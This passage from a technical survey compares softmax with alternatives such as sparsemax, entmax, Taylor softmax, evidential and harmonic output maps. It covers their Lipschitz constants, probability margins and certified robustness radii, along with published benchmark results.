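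$$\text{probability margin of sparsemax} = \min(1,\ g).$$

Adding the class wolf to cat, dog and fox lowers softmax's margin at temperature 1 from 0.226 to 0.172 but leaves sparsemax's margin at 0.5.

A fair comparison needs equal Lipschitz constants. Sparsemax at $t = 1$ has a constant of 1, and so does softmax at $t = 1/2$. The table gives their margins when the winner has a logit of 0.5 and every rival has a logit of 0:

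| Classes | Softmax, $t = 1/2$ | Sparsemax, $t = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.462 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.147 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.017 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.0017 | 0.5 |

This result does not depend on exact zeros. With 1,000 classes, sparsemax gives the winner 0.5005 and each rival 0.0005, so every class has positive probability. Softmax gives them 0.0027 and 0.0010. Sparsemax fixes the difference between two probabilities, whereas softmax fixes their ratio, so the difference under softmax becomes tiny when 1,000 classes share the total.

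Sparsemax is the best possible map by this measure among those that treat all classes alike, meaning that swapping two logits swaps their probabilities. For any such map, swapping the top two logits, which differ by $g$, moves the logit vector by $\sqrt{2}\,g$ and the output by $\sqrt{2}$ times the probability margin. A map with Lipschitz constant $L$ therefore has a margin of at most $\min(1, Lg)$. Sparsemax at temperature $t$ has $L = 1/t$ and a margin of $\min(1, g/t)$, so it reaches this limit for every logit vector.

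Sparsemax's practical advantage is smaller than the table suggests, because with many classes softmax does better at a lower temperature. In the earlier example with a logit gap of 1, the best softmax temperatures gave certified radii of 0.310 for 10 classes and 0.140 for 1,000. Sparsemax at $t = 1$ gives 0.707 in both cases, or 2.3 and 5 times as much. If only one other class is close, the advantage nearly disappears, as in the two-class row.

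Sparsemax needs a suitable temperature too. For a network with Lipschitz constant $K$, its certified radius is

$$\frac{\min(t,\ g)}{\sqrt{2}\,K}.$$

This equals the radius computed directly from the logits if $t$ is at least $g$, but if $t$ is smaller, sparsemax uses only part of the gap. The ordinary ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues examined had a logit gap of 10.2 on one image, so sparsemax at $t = 1$ would use less than a tenth of it. It would also assign the top class a probability of exactly 1, as it does for every image with a gap above 1. Distinguishing fairly confident predictions from very confident ones would require a higher temperature.

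### Other ways to measure smoothness

Epasto and colleagues studied which map is best under different measures of smoothness and of closeness to the maximum. Softmax is best, up to a constant factor, if a Rényi divergence measures the change in the output. These divergences, which include the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compare probabilities by their ratios. Maps that produce exact zeros therefore do badly, because a rise from zero to any positive probability is an infinite ratio. With $c$ classes, softmax can keep the average shortfall from the maximum below $\delta$ with a Lipschitz constant of at most $2\log(c)/\delta$, and they prove that every map needs a constant greater than $(\log c - 2)/(4\delta)$.

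When outputs are compared using ordinary distances between probability vectors, other maps do better than softmax. One is the piecewise linear soft-max of Epasto and colleagues, which sorts the logits, discards any that lie more than $\delta$ below the largest, and multiplies the rest by a fixed matrix. The discarded classes therefore get zero probability, whereas softmax only keeps the average shortfall from the largest logit small. The Lipschitz constant of piecewise linear soft-max for Euclidean distance is at most $4/\delta$, regardless of the number of classes.

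The advantage over softmax grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, for the same reason that softmax needs a lower temperature to keep its margin. If the largest logit exceeds the other $c-1$ logits, all equal, by $2\delta$, softmax must give it at least half the probability to keep the average shortfall within $\delta$. This requires $\exp(2\delta/t) \ge c-1$, so softmax's Lipschitz constant is at least $\log(c-1)/(4\delta)$.

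Sparsemax avoids this cost as well. For classes with positive probability, differences between logits are $t$ times the differences between probabilities, so the average shortfall is

$$t\sum_i p_i(p_{\max} - p_i) = t\Big(p_{\max} - \sum_i p_i^2\Big) \le t\,(p_{\max} - p_{\max}^2) \le \frac{t}{4}.$$

A temperature of $4\delta$ is therefore low enough, which gives sparsemax a Lipschitz constant of $1/(4\delta)$ for any number of classes. Softmax's constant must be at least $0.55/\delta$ for 10 classes and $2.21/\delta$ for 1,000, based on varying the winner's lead to find the worst case. The earlier two-class argument shows that no map can go below $1/(8\delta)$, so sparsemax is within a factor of two of the limit.

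Piecewise linear soft-max and sparsemax give similar outputs. With $\delta = 1$, piecewise linear soft-max maps the four logits above to 0.683, 0.183, 0.133 and 0, while sparsemax gives 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. If sparsemax has temperature $\delta$, both maps have the same probability margin, $\min(1, g/\delta)$. But for three classes, piecewise linear soft-max can stretch Euclidean distances by a factor of about $1.05/\delta$, compared with $1/\delta$ for sparsemax, so it offers no advantage for a Euclidean certificate of the label.

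Piecewise linear soft-max can change much less than sparsemax when the change in output is measured by the sum of absolute changes. Suppose 1,000 logits start equal, then half rise by 0.001 and the other half fall by 0.001. Sparsemax starts with a probability of 0.001 for every class and ends with 0.002 for half the classes and zero for the rest, so the changes sum to 1. For piecewise linear soft-max with $\delta = 1$, the bound proved by Epasto and colleagues limits the sum to 0.19. They also prove that for some inputs to the general version of sparsemax, the ratio of this sum to the Euclidean change in the logits grows with the square root of the number of classes.

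This matters for guarantees about the whole distribution. A certificate for the label compares only two probabilities at a time, and in this example each changed by 0.001.

### Temperature under other names

Two generalisations of sparsemax introduce a new parameter that turns out to act as a temperature. In its basic form, the sparsegen map of Laha and colleagues minimises $\|p - z\|^2 - \lambda\|p\|^2$ over the simplex, with $\lambda < 1$. A positive $\lambda$ rewards concentrated outputs and a negative one rewards spread-out outputs. Completing the square turns the objective into

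$$(1-\lambda)\left\|p - \frac{z}{1-\lambda}\right\|^2$$

plus terms that don't involve $p$. Sparsegen is therefore sparsemax at temperature $1-\lambda$, and its Lipschitz constant is $1/(1-\lambda)$. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the map approaches hardmax and the constant grows without limit.

Delattre and colleagues instead change the total that the outputs must sum to. Their $r$-simplex contains the vectors with non-negative entries that sum to $r$, the simplex mass, and they project the logits onto it. Any point of the $r$-simplex is $r$ times a point $q$ of the ordinary simplex, and

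$$\|rq - z\|^2 = r^2\left\|q - \frac{z}{r}\right\|^2.$$

The nearest point is thus $r$ times $\text{sparsemax}(z/r)$, so changing the mass to $r$ is equivalent to applying sparsemax at temperature $r$ and multiplying the output by $r$. For the four-class example with $r = 2$, the output is 1.033 for cat, 0.533 for dog, 0.433 for wolf and 0 for fox.

The Lipschitz constant stays at 1 because the two factors of $r$ cancel, and the margin is $\min(r, g)$. This agrees with Delattre and colleagues' remark that the map preserves margins smaller than $r$. The basic certificate is then $\min(r, g)/(\sqrt{2}K)$, exactly what sparsemax gives at temperature $r$. Changing the mass therefore gives no control over this certificate beyond what temperature gives, though randomized smoothing also uses the bounded range of the output.

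### Entmax, between softmax and sparsemax

Blondel, Martins and Niculae (2019), in *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses*, describe hardmax, softmax and sparsemax as versions of one recipe:

$$\max_{p \in \Delta}\ \sum_i p_i z_i - \Omega(p).$$

Here the regulariser $\Omega$ penalises concentrated outputs. It is zero for hardmax and minus the entropy for softmax. With $\Omega(p) = \frac{1}{2}\|p\|^2$, the result is sparsemax, because expanding $-\frac{1}{2}\|p-z\|^2$ gives the same objective up to a term that doesn't depend on $p$. Any regulariser that treats all classes alike preserves the order of the logits. If the regulariser is strictly convex, multiplying it by $t$ has the same effect as dividing the logits by $t$.

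The recipe suggests looking for regularisers between those of softmax and sparsemax. The Tsallis entropies, which come from statistical physics, provide them:

$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\sum_i \left(p_i - p_i^\alpha\right).$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1 this becomes the ordinary entropy, and at $\alpha = 2$ it equals $\frac{1}{2}(1 - \|p\|^2)$. Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, gave the resulting maps the name entmax. Setting the derivative of the objective equal across the classes with positive probability gives, for $\alpha > 1$,

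$$\text{entmax}_i(z) = \max\big(0,\ (\alpha-1)z_i - \tau\big)^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

Like sparsemax, entmax subtracts a threshold and replaces negative values with zero, but it then raises the result to a power. At $\alpha = 1.5$ the power is 2, and Peters and colleagues find the threshold exactly by sorting the logits and solving a quadratic equation. For other values of $\alpha$ they use bisection, repeatedly trying a threshold, checking whether the probabilities sum to more or less than 1, and halving the interval that contains the correct threshold.

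For the four-class example at temperature 1, entmax gives results between those of softmax and sparsemax:

| Map | Cat | Dog | Wolf | Fox | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.437 | 0.265 | 0.240 | 0.059 | 0.172 |
| Entmax, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 0.556 | 0.246 | 0.199 | 0 | 0.310 |
| Sparsemax | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.500 |

The maps also differ in steepness. Peters and colleagues show that the Jacobian of entmax is

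$$J = \text{diag}(s) - \frac{ss^\top}{\sum_i s_i}, \qquad s_i = p_i^{2-\alpha}\ \text{ if } p_i > 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this gives $s = p$ and the softmax Jacobian, and at $\alpha = 2$ it gives the sparsemax Jacobian. The second term cannot increase the largest eigenvalue of $J$, so that eigenvalue is at most the largest $s_i$. For $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, no $s_i$ exceeds 1, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

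How close the Lipschitz constant comes to 1 depends on the number of classes. With two classes, the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian is $2s_1s_2/(s_1+s_2)$. At $\alpha = 1.5$, its maximum is 0.707, reached when the probabilities are equal. With 1,000 classes, suppose the top class has probability 0.9 and the other classes share the rest equally. The top class then has $s_i = 0.949$, and the others have only 0.010 each, but together they sum to 10. Because this sum is large, the threshold barely moves when the top logit rises, and the top probability increases at a rate close to 0.949. The largest eigenvalue in this case is 0.867. As the number of classes grows, the constant approaches 1, while softmax's stays at 1/2.

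Entmax with $\alpha = 1.5$ is thus almost as steep as sparsemax when there are many classes, but its margin is smaller. With a logit of 0.5 for the winner and 0 for every rival, entmax's margin at temperature 1 is 0.204 for 10 classes and 0.078 for 1,000, while sparsemax's is 0.5 in both cases. As the number of classes grows, softmax's margin vanishes, but entmax's can't fall below 0.0625 in this example. The threshold approaches zero, so the margin approaches the square of the winner's scaled logit, $0.25^2 = 0.0625$.

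Above $\alpha = 2$, the exponent $2-\alpha$ is negative, so a small positive probability gives a very large $s_i$. If two classes both have a tiny probability $\varepsilon$, raising one logit and lowering the other changes the output at a rate of $\varepsilon^{2-\alpha}$, which grows without bound as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. At $\alpha = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the rate is 10,000. This requires a third class to hold the remaining probability, so the Lipschitz constant stays finite when there are only two classes. With three or more classes, sparsemax is the sharpest member of the family that is still Lipschitz.

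### Training losses that reach zero

Sparsemax needs a different training loss because it can give the correct class a probability of exactly zero, which makes the log loss infinite. Martins and Astudillo considered adding a small constant to every probability before taking the logarithm, but the resulting loss isn't convex. They instead looked for a convex loss whose gradient has the same simple form as that of the log loss with softmax.

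Blondel and colleagues generalised their solution to every map in the recipe and called the results Fenchel-Young losses:

$$\ell(z, y) = \max_{p \in \Delta}\Big[\sum_i p_i z_i - \Omega(p)\Big] - \big[z_y - \Omega(e_y)\big].$$

The loss is the value of the objective at the map's output minus its value at $e_y$, the corner of the simplex for the correct class. It is convex in the logits and never negative, and for a strictly convex regulariser its gradient is $p - e_y$. The softmax loss is the usual log loss. In the four-class example, the sparsemax loss is 0.07 if the photograph shows a cat and 2.07 if it shows a fox. The gradient in the fox case is $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1, -1)$, so training still corrects the mistake.

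Blondel and colleagues show that, for entropies such as those of softmax and entmax, the expected loss is smallest when the map's output equals the true probabilities, as with a proper scoring rule. In the earlier example where 70% of the photographs show cats, sparsemax outputs the correct probability of 0.7 at a logit gap of 0.4.

The sparsemax loss can reach exactly zero. Blondel and colleagues define the separation margin of a loss as the smallest logit gap in favour of the correct class that guarantees zero loss. This margin is 1 for sparsemax and $1/(\alpha-1)$ for entmax, which gives 2 at $\alpha = 1.5$ and 10 at $\alpha = 1.1$. Softmax has no separation margin because its log loss is positive at every gap.

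A finite separation margin and exact zeros both result from the entropy having a finite slope at zero probability. Suppose the entropy is a sum of terms $h(p_i)$, where $h$ has slope $h'$, and all the probability is on the winner. Moving a small amount $\varepsilon$ to a rival whose logit is lower by $g$ reduces the average logit by $g\varepsilon$ and raises the entropy by about $[h'(0) - h'(1)]\,\varepsilon$. The move increases the sum of the two only if $g$ is less than $h'(0) - h'(1)$.

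For the Tsallis entropies with $\alpha > 1$, this difference is $1/(\alpha-1)$. At larger gaps, the map gives the rival class zero probability and the loss is zero. For the ordinary entropy, $h'(p) = -1 - \log p$, which grows without bound as $p$ approaches 0. Raising a rival's probability slightly above zero therefore always increases the objective, so softmax never produces a zero and its loss never vanishes. Blondel and colleagues prove that exact zeros and a finite separation margin are equivalent for all entropies of this form that are strictly concave and zero at the corners. For entropies that aren't sums of separate terms, they prove only that a map able to reach the whole simplex has a finite separation margin.

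A sparsemax loss of zero can certify robustness. At temperature $t$, the loss is zero exactly when the correct logit leads by at least $t$. If the network has Lipschitz constant $K$, the certified radius is then at least $t/(\sqrt{2}K)$, so a target radius of 0.25 with $K = 1$ requires a temperature of 0.354. Tsuzuku and colleagues built a similar target into their training by lowering the correct logit relative to the others. Once an example reaches zero loss, it has no further effect on training, so if the temperature is too low, training stops widening the gap too soon. The log loss keeps falling as the gap widens, but by less and less.

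### Results on classification tasks

The published comparisons measure accuracy rather than robustness, and most concern examples with several correct labels, where exact zeros are most natural. In 2016 Martins and Astudillo trained linear classifiers on five such datasets. The table shows their F1 scores, which combine how many predicted labels are right with how many correct labels the classifier finds, averaged over the labels:

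| Dataset | Labels | Softmax loss | Sparsemax loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene (images) | 6 | 75.0 | 74.6 |
| Emotions (music) | 6 | 67.5 | 66.1 |
| Birds (audio) | 19 | 37.1 | 39.1 |
| Reuters (news) | 103 | 56.3 | 61.3 |
| CAL500 (music) | 174 | 23.5 | 26.2 |

Sparsemax did better than softmax on the three datasets with more labels and slightly worse on the other two. This fits the theory about numbers of classes, but there were only five datasets, and the CAL500 test set had only 100 songs. A third method, which trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label, scored 60.0 on Reuters, so most of softmax's deficit there may be because it is poorly suited to multi-label data.

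Martins and Astudillo also replaced softmax with sparsemax for computing attention weights over words in a network that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy was 82.2% with sparsemax and 82.1% with softmax.

Blondel and colleagues (2019) tested linear models that predict what share of each example belongs to each label. Across seven datasets, the losses for softmax, entmax at $\alpha = 1.5$ and sparsemax had average ranks of 2.57, 2.71 and 2.14 by one measure of error, where lower is better. Choosing $\alpha$ separately for each dataset on held-out data gave the best rank, 1.43. The differences in error were mostly small. On Scene, the dataset closest to ordinary classification, with about one label per image, softmax had a lower mean squared error than sparsemax (0.344 versus 0.363).

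The clearest gain comes from word inflection, a task with one correct answer. Peters and colleagues trained networks to inflect words, such as turning "draw" into its past participle, by choosing one letter at a time. With a large training set, the average accuracy over many languages was 93.2% with softmax, 94.4% with entmax at $\alpha = 1.5$ and 94.6% with sparsemax, which made about a fifth fewer errors than softmax. With less training data, the accuracies were 82.6%, 84.9% and 85.0%, respectively.

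For "draw", the best model from Peters and colleagues gave positive probability to exactly three spellings, including "drawn" and "drawed". A softmax model would give some probability to every possible string of letters. Peters and colleagues changed both the training loss and the output map, so their results don't show which change produced the gain. For a network already trained with softmax, replacing only the output map would not change the top-ranked class at each step.

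## Normalising scores without exponentials

Softmax makes every score positive by exponentiating it and then divides by the total. Sparsemax replaces both steps. A smaller change is to keep the division and swap the exponential for some other positive function $g$:

$$p_i = \frac{g(z_i)}{\sum_j g(z_j)}.$$

de Brébisson and Vincent (2015), in *An Exploration of Softmax Alternatives Belonging to the Spherical Loss Family*, describe this family and remark that picking the exponential from it seems somewhat arbitrary. People have proposed other choices to speed up training, to measure uncertainty or to make networks easier to interpret. None of them was designing for robustness certificates, but the formulas settle most of what a certificate needs.

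Since $g(z_i) = \exp(\log g(z_i))$, every map in the family is softmax applied to the modified logits $\log g(z_i)$. Softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, and $\log g$ changes at a rate of $g'/g$, so the whole map has a Lipschitz constant of at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\sup_z \frac{|g'(z)|}{g(z)}.$$

With two classes this value is exact, because two equal logits at the steepest point of $\log g$ reach it.

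### Squares and polynomials

Spherical softmax uses $g(z) = z^2$. For the cat, dog and fox logits $(2,\ 1.5,\ 0)$, it gives probabilities of 0.64, 0.36 and 0. Taylor softmax uses $g(z) = 1 + z + z^2/2$, the first three terms of the exponential's power series, and gives 0.519, 0.377 and 0.104.

Normalising with squares instead of exponentials makes training faster when there are very many classes, as in a language model that picks the next word. If the last hidden layer $h$ has $d$ numbers and there are $D$ classes, an ordinary training step on the output weights $W$ takes on the order of $dD$ operations. But the logits are $Wh$, so the sum of their squares is $h^\top(W^\top W)h$. A program that keeps the $d \times d$ matrix $W^\top W$ up to date never has to compute all the logits, and a step takes only on the order of $d^2$ operations. With 500 hidden numbers and 100,000 words, $d^2$ is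 250,000, while $dD$ is 50 million.

Spherical softmax does not depend on the scale of the logits. This has some appeal, since multiplying the last layer by 10 no longer inflates the confidence, but it also rules out a finite Lipschitz constant, as the first section showed. For two equal logits $z$, the slope is $1/|z|$, which is 100 at $z = 0.01$ and grows without limit closer to the origin. The map cannot be made continuous at the origin, because the limit depends on the direction of approach.

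In practice, de Brébisson and Vincent add a small constant $\epsilon$ to each square for numerical stability, and they found that it needs careful tuning. Adding $\epsilon$ also makes the map Lipschitz, but the map is then no longer exactly scale-invariant. The ratio $2z/(z^2+\epsilon)$ has a maximum of $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so the two-class Lipschitz constant is $1/(2\sqrt{\epsilon})$, or about 3.6 for $\epsilon = 0.0198$, which they used in one language experiment.

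Spherical softmax also ignores sign. Given logits of $(-3,\ 2,\ 0)$, it puts 69% on the class with the lowest logit. Taylor softmax has a milder version of the same fault, because

$$1 + z + \tfrac{1}{2}z^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(z+1)^2 + 1\right].$$

Taylor softmax is spherical softmax with $\epsilon = 1$, after adding 1 to every logit. Its two-class Lipschitz constant is 1/2, the same as softmax's, but it reverses the order of logits below −1. A logit of −5 gets the same weight as a logit of 3, and more than a logit of 2. Replacing softmax with Taylor softmax in a trained network could therefore change the predicted label. A network trained with Taylor softmax from the start can adapt, but it predicts the class with the largest $|z+1|$, so the ordinary logit gap does not determine the label.

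de Brébisson and Vincent trained networks with each map and the log loss. The first three rows below show error rates. The last two show perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss, for language models with 10,000 words. Lower is better throughout.

| Dataset | Classes | Softmax | Spherical softmax | Taylor softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 0.812% | 0.828% | 0.785% |
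| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8.52% | 8.37% | 8.07% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32.4% | 33.1% | 33.1% |
| Penn Treebank | 10,000 | 126.7 | 149.2 | 147.2 |
| One Billion Word | 10,000 | 19.2 | 29.4 | 28.4 |

Taylor softmax seems to outperform softmax on CIFAR-10, where its lead is large compared with the spread over ten runs. Its lead on MNIST is about two standard errors. On CIFAR-100 the error rates are too close to show which is better, but softmax has a clearly lower log loss, at 1.69 against 1.88 for Taylor softmax. With 10,000 classes softmax performs much better, which weakens the case for maps whose main advantage is supposed to be speed with many classes.

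De Brébisson and Vincent tested whether losing the sign of the logits hurts performance by applying softmax to their absolute values, and perplexity on Penn Treebank rose only from 126.7 to 128.2. They suggest that the squared alternatives do worse because squaring separates a few leading classes from the rest less strongly than the exponential does. The required logit gaps support this explanation. To give one word out of 10,000 a probability of 0.9 when the others have equal logits, softmax needs a gap of 11.4, whereas Taylor softmax needs 300 even if the other logits are all −1, the value that minimises their weight.

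Higher-order polynomials behave more like the exponential. *Exploring Alternatives to Softmax Function* (Banerjee, Prasad C et al., 2020) tested polynomials of even order from 2 to 10, which are always positive. On CIFAR-100, order 2 scored 44.7% and order 6 scored 49.9%, compared with 48.6% for softmax. Some of the gain over softmax comes from reporting the best of five orders, and two softmax runs in the same paper differ by 0.3 points. The higher orders still reverse the ranking of low logits, but the turning point falls to about −1.6 for order 4 and −3.3 for order 10.

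### Adding one to the evidence

Another choice for $g$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If every logit is negative, the total is zero and the scores cannot be normalised. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) notes that this happens often with a ReLU normaliser that Mohassel and Zhang proposed for privacy-preserving computation, where exponentials take a lot of computation. Adding 1 to each class's score avoids the problem and gives $g(z) = \max(0, z) + 1$.

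Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, arrived at this formula because they wanted a network whose output could express complete uncertainty. They treat the ReLU outputs as amounts of evidence $e_i$ and use $\alpha_i = e_i + 1$ as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over the simplex. Its mean has components $\alpha_i/S$, where $S$ is the sum of the $\alpha_i$, and $c/S$ measures the uncertainty for $c$ classes. With no evidence, the uncertainty is 1 and the output is the centre of the simplex.

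The logits $(2,\ 1.5,\ 0)$ give probabilities of 0.462, 0.385 and 0.154, with an uncertainty of 0.46. Multiplying the logits by 10 lowers the uncertainty to 0.08 but only changes the probabilities to 0.553, 0.421 and 0.026. The probability of cat never exceeds $2/3.5 = 0.571$ at any scale. As the temperature falls, this map approaches division by the sum, whereas softmax and sparsemax approach hardmax.

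For two classes the Lipschitz constant is 1/2, since $g'/g = 1/(1+z)$ is at most 1. More classes make the map flatter, because each adds 1 to the denominator whether or not it has any evidence. If the leader has a logit of 1 and no rival is above 0, the margin is $1/(c+1)$. The Lipschitz constant is the largest value of $\sqrt{c}\,\|p\|/S$, and it shrinks too. The last column gives the certified radius for a network whose own constant is 1:

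| Classes | Margin | Lipschitz constant | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.471 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.1 | 0.643 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.276 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.089 |

The margin alone understates robustness. With 10 classes, the certificate is twice softmax's best of 0.310 and close to the 0.707 that the logits support. With 1,000 classes, it falls below softmax's best of 0.140, and no temperature can raise it noticeably.

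*Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) describes the $c$ in the denominator as a prior weight, and some later versions make this weight tunable through a parameter $\lambda$. With ReLU, $\lambda$ again acts as a temperature, because $\max(0,z) + \lambda = \lambda(\max(0, z/\lambda) + 1)$ and the outer $\lambda$ cancels in the division. A smaller $\lambda$ increases both the margin and the Lipschitz constant.

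Sensoy and colleagues reported 99.3% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 99.4% for an ordinary softmax network. On five classes of CIFAR-10, their network scored 83% and the softmax network 76%. A softmax network with dropout, which randomly switches off units, scored 84% on the same five classes, so the output map may not explain the gain.

The ReLU version trained poorly on harder datasets. Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, found that with Sensoy and colleagues' squared-error loss it reached only 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, almost 40 points below softmax. ReLU is flat for negative inputs, so an example with no evidence for any class has a gradient of zero and the network never learns from it. In a demonstration with four digits, the network learned two and stayed at zero evidence on the others.

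Pandey and Yu then used a log loss and compared three ways of producing evidence. On CIFAR-100, ReLU reached 61.3% accuracy, softplus (a smooth version of ReLU, $\log(1+e^z)$) 74.5% and the exponential 76.1%. An extra loss term that raises the correct class's evidence when it is low added another 0.3 points. The most accurate normaliser in the group is therefore $e^z + 1$, which still uses an exponential. Changing the loss had an even larger effect than changing the function, as softplus had reached 15.7% with the squared-error loss.

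In *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) treat softmax as a case of the same construction. If the evidence is $e^z$ and no 1 is added to it, the Dirichlet mean is exactly softmax. They also show that, as evidence grows, averaging a smooth loss over the Dirichlet distribution gives nearly the same result as evaluating the loss at the mean, so an ordinary loss can replace the more complicated evidential one.

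On a 30-word speech recognition task, Hayta and colleagues got 97.2% accuracy with softmax, 97.1% with softplus without an added 1, and 96.8% with softplus plus 1, which are close to ties given the spread over five runs. They also tested abstention by rejecting outputs that were too spread out, with the threshold set so that accepted answers were 99.9% accurate. Adding 1 did not improve abstention, at least on this task. Softmax gave accepted, correct answers on 88.4% of all examples and softplus plus 1 on 83.6%, though the latter figure varied by several points between runs.

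### Distances to class centres

Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, replace the logits with distances. Each class has a learned centre $w_i$, and if the network's last hidden layer $x$ lies at distance $d_i$ from it, then

$$p_i = \frac{1/d_i^{\,n}}{\sum_j 1/d_j^{\,n}}.$$

With $n = 1$ and distances of 1 and 3, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. A class's probability reaches 1 at a distance of zero, whereas softmax needs an infinite logit gap. The weights can therefore settle at a finite size, and each centre resembles a typical member of its class. On MNIST, a one-layer network scored 92.49% with this method and 92.50% with softmax. GPT-2, a small language model, reached a loss of 3.146 with this method and 3.159 with softmax, but the peak learning rate was ten times higher with this method, so the output map may not explain the difference.

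Multiplying all the distances by the same factor leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the map from distances to probabilities isn't Lipschitz. The probabilities are less sensitive to $x$ than this suggests, because the centres are fixed and $x$ can't approach all of them at once. For two classes with centres a distance $D$ apart, the probability of a class changes at a rate of at most $n/D$ as $x$ moves. With the $n = 28$ that Baek and colleagues used for GPT-2, the probability can still change steeply unless the centres are far apart.

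The predicted label is the class with the nearest centre, whatever the value of $n$. Expanding $\|x - w_i\|^2$ shows that this is the class with the highest $w_i \cdot x - \|w_i\|^2/2$, so an ordinary layer of logits with an added constant for each class can produce the same boundaries. Baek and colleagues show an example where their method separates a point from four others surrounding it and softmax fails, but their softmax logits omit those constants.

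### How the maps fare on the properties

The table compares these maps on the properties from the first section. For the harmonic map, keeping order means that a smaller distance never gets a lower probability.

| Map | Keeps order | Ignores an added constant | Ignores rescaling | Lipschitz constant, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical softmax, $\epsilon = 0$ | no | no | yes | none |
| Spherical softmax, $\epsilon > 0$ | no | no | no | $1/(2\sqrt{\epsilon})$ |
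| Taylor softmax | no | no | no | 1/2 |
| ReLU plus one | yes, with ties | no | no | 1/2 |
| Softplus plus one | yes | no | no | 0.16 |
| Harmonic | yes | no | yes | none in the distances |

Ties matter more for ReLU plus one than for sparsemax. *Is Softmax Loss all you need?* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026) calls a map weakly order-preserving if it can give two different logits the same probability. Sparsemax does this only to classes it gives zero probability, but ReLU plus one can do it to the highest-scoring classes. If every logit is negative, all the classes tie and there is no label to certify.

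Few studies have certified classifiers that use these maps. The papers that introduced spherical softmax, Taylor softmax and the harmonic output report no certified radii. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) used randomized smoothing to certify Dirichlet-based classifiers, a group that includes the plus-one normaliser, and describes this as the first such study. Because randomized smoothing works for any network, it doesn't test whether the map's own smoothness is useful. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) trains a plus-one classifier on adversarial examples, which yields no certificate.

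Certified radii computed through these maps would change when a constant is added to every logit. Laha and colleagues wanted scores of 100 and 101 to give nearly equal probabilities, and these maps do that. As a result, a logit gap of 1 gives a plus-one margin of 0.333 at $(1, 0)$ but only 0.005 at $(101, 100)$. For a network with Lipschitz constant 1, the certified radius drops from 0.471 to 0.007, although the logits themselves support a radius of 0.707 in both cases.

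## Certifying on the logits, with no output map

In every example so far, the radius computed through an output map was at most the radius computed from the logits. This is true for all continuous maps that preserve the order of the logits, as long as the certificate multiplies the network's Lipschitz constant by the map's. People who build networks with a known Lipschitz constant therefore leave the output map out of the certificate. They run the network once and divide the logit gap by $\sqrt{2}$ times the constant. They use softmax only in the training loss, where it still matters a great deal.

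### The map does not move the decision boundary

If an output map added after training keeps the order of the logits, the class with the largest logit gets the largest probability, for the original image and for every image near it. The nearest image with a different label is therefore the same one as before, at the same distance. Changing the temperature or sparsity of such a map would not have made the ordinary ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues examined any more robust.

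Dividing all the logits by a constant doesn't move the boundary. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) use this to argue that a small Lipschitz constant doesn't limit what a classifier can learn. Every ordinary network has some Lipschitz constant $L$, usually unknown, and dividing its logits by $L$ gives a network with constant 1, the same accuracy and the same resistance to attacks. They also trained a network with constant 1 to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels, so the constraint still allows very complicated boundaries.

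Rescaling a finished network rarely gives useful certificates, because the product of the layers' constants is usually a loose bound on $L$. Prach and Lampert (2022) explain in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* that each layer stretches vectors by its full constant only in certain directions, and these rarely line up from one layer to the next. Dividing by the product therefore shrinks the logit gaps far more than necessary.

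They solve this by constraining each layer during training. They divide the $i$-th column of any weight matrix $P$ by the square root of $\sum_j |P^\top P|_{ij}$ and prove that the resulting matrix never lengthens a vector. If the columns are orthogonal, the division only rescales them to length 1, and the layer preserves the length of every vector. Other matrices shrink some vectors more than necessary, which makes large gaps harder to reach, so training tends towards nearly orthogonal matrices.

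Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, make layers exactly orthogonal with the formula $W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$. Multiplying a vector by $W$ reverses its component in the column space of $V$ and leaves the rest unchanged, so the vector keeps its length.

### Why no symmetric map enlarges the certificate

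As the comparison of sparsemax with softmax showed, a map that treats all classes alike has a probability margin of at most its Lipschitz constant $L_s$ times the logit gap $g$. The same limit holds for any Lipschitz map $s$ that never reverses the order of two logits, even if it treats classes differently in other ways. The proof replaces the logits of the top two classes $a$ and $b$ of a logit vector $z$ with their mean, which gives a vector $z'$ at distance $g/\sqrt{2}$ from $z$.

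At $z'$ the two classes must have equal probabilities. If $s$ gave $a$ the higher probability there, it would still do so after a small enough rise in the logit of $b$, and would then have reversed their order. The same holds with $a$ and $b$ exchanged. The probability margin $m$ at $z$ is therefore entirely due to the move from $z'$ to $z$. Writing $d = s(z) - s(z')$ for the change in output, the margin is

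$$m = d_a - d_b \le \sqrt{2}\,\|d\| \le \sqrt{2}\,L_s\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}} = L_s\,g.$$

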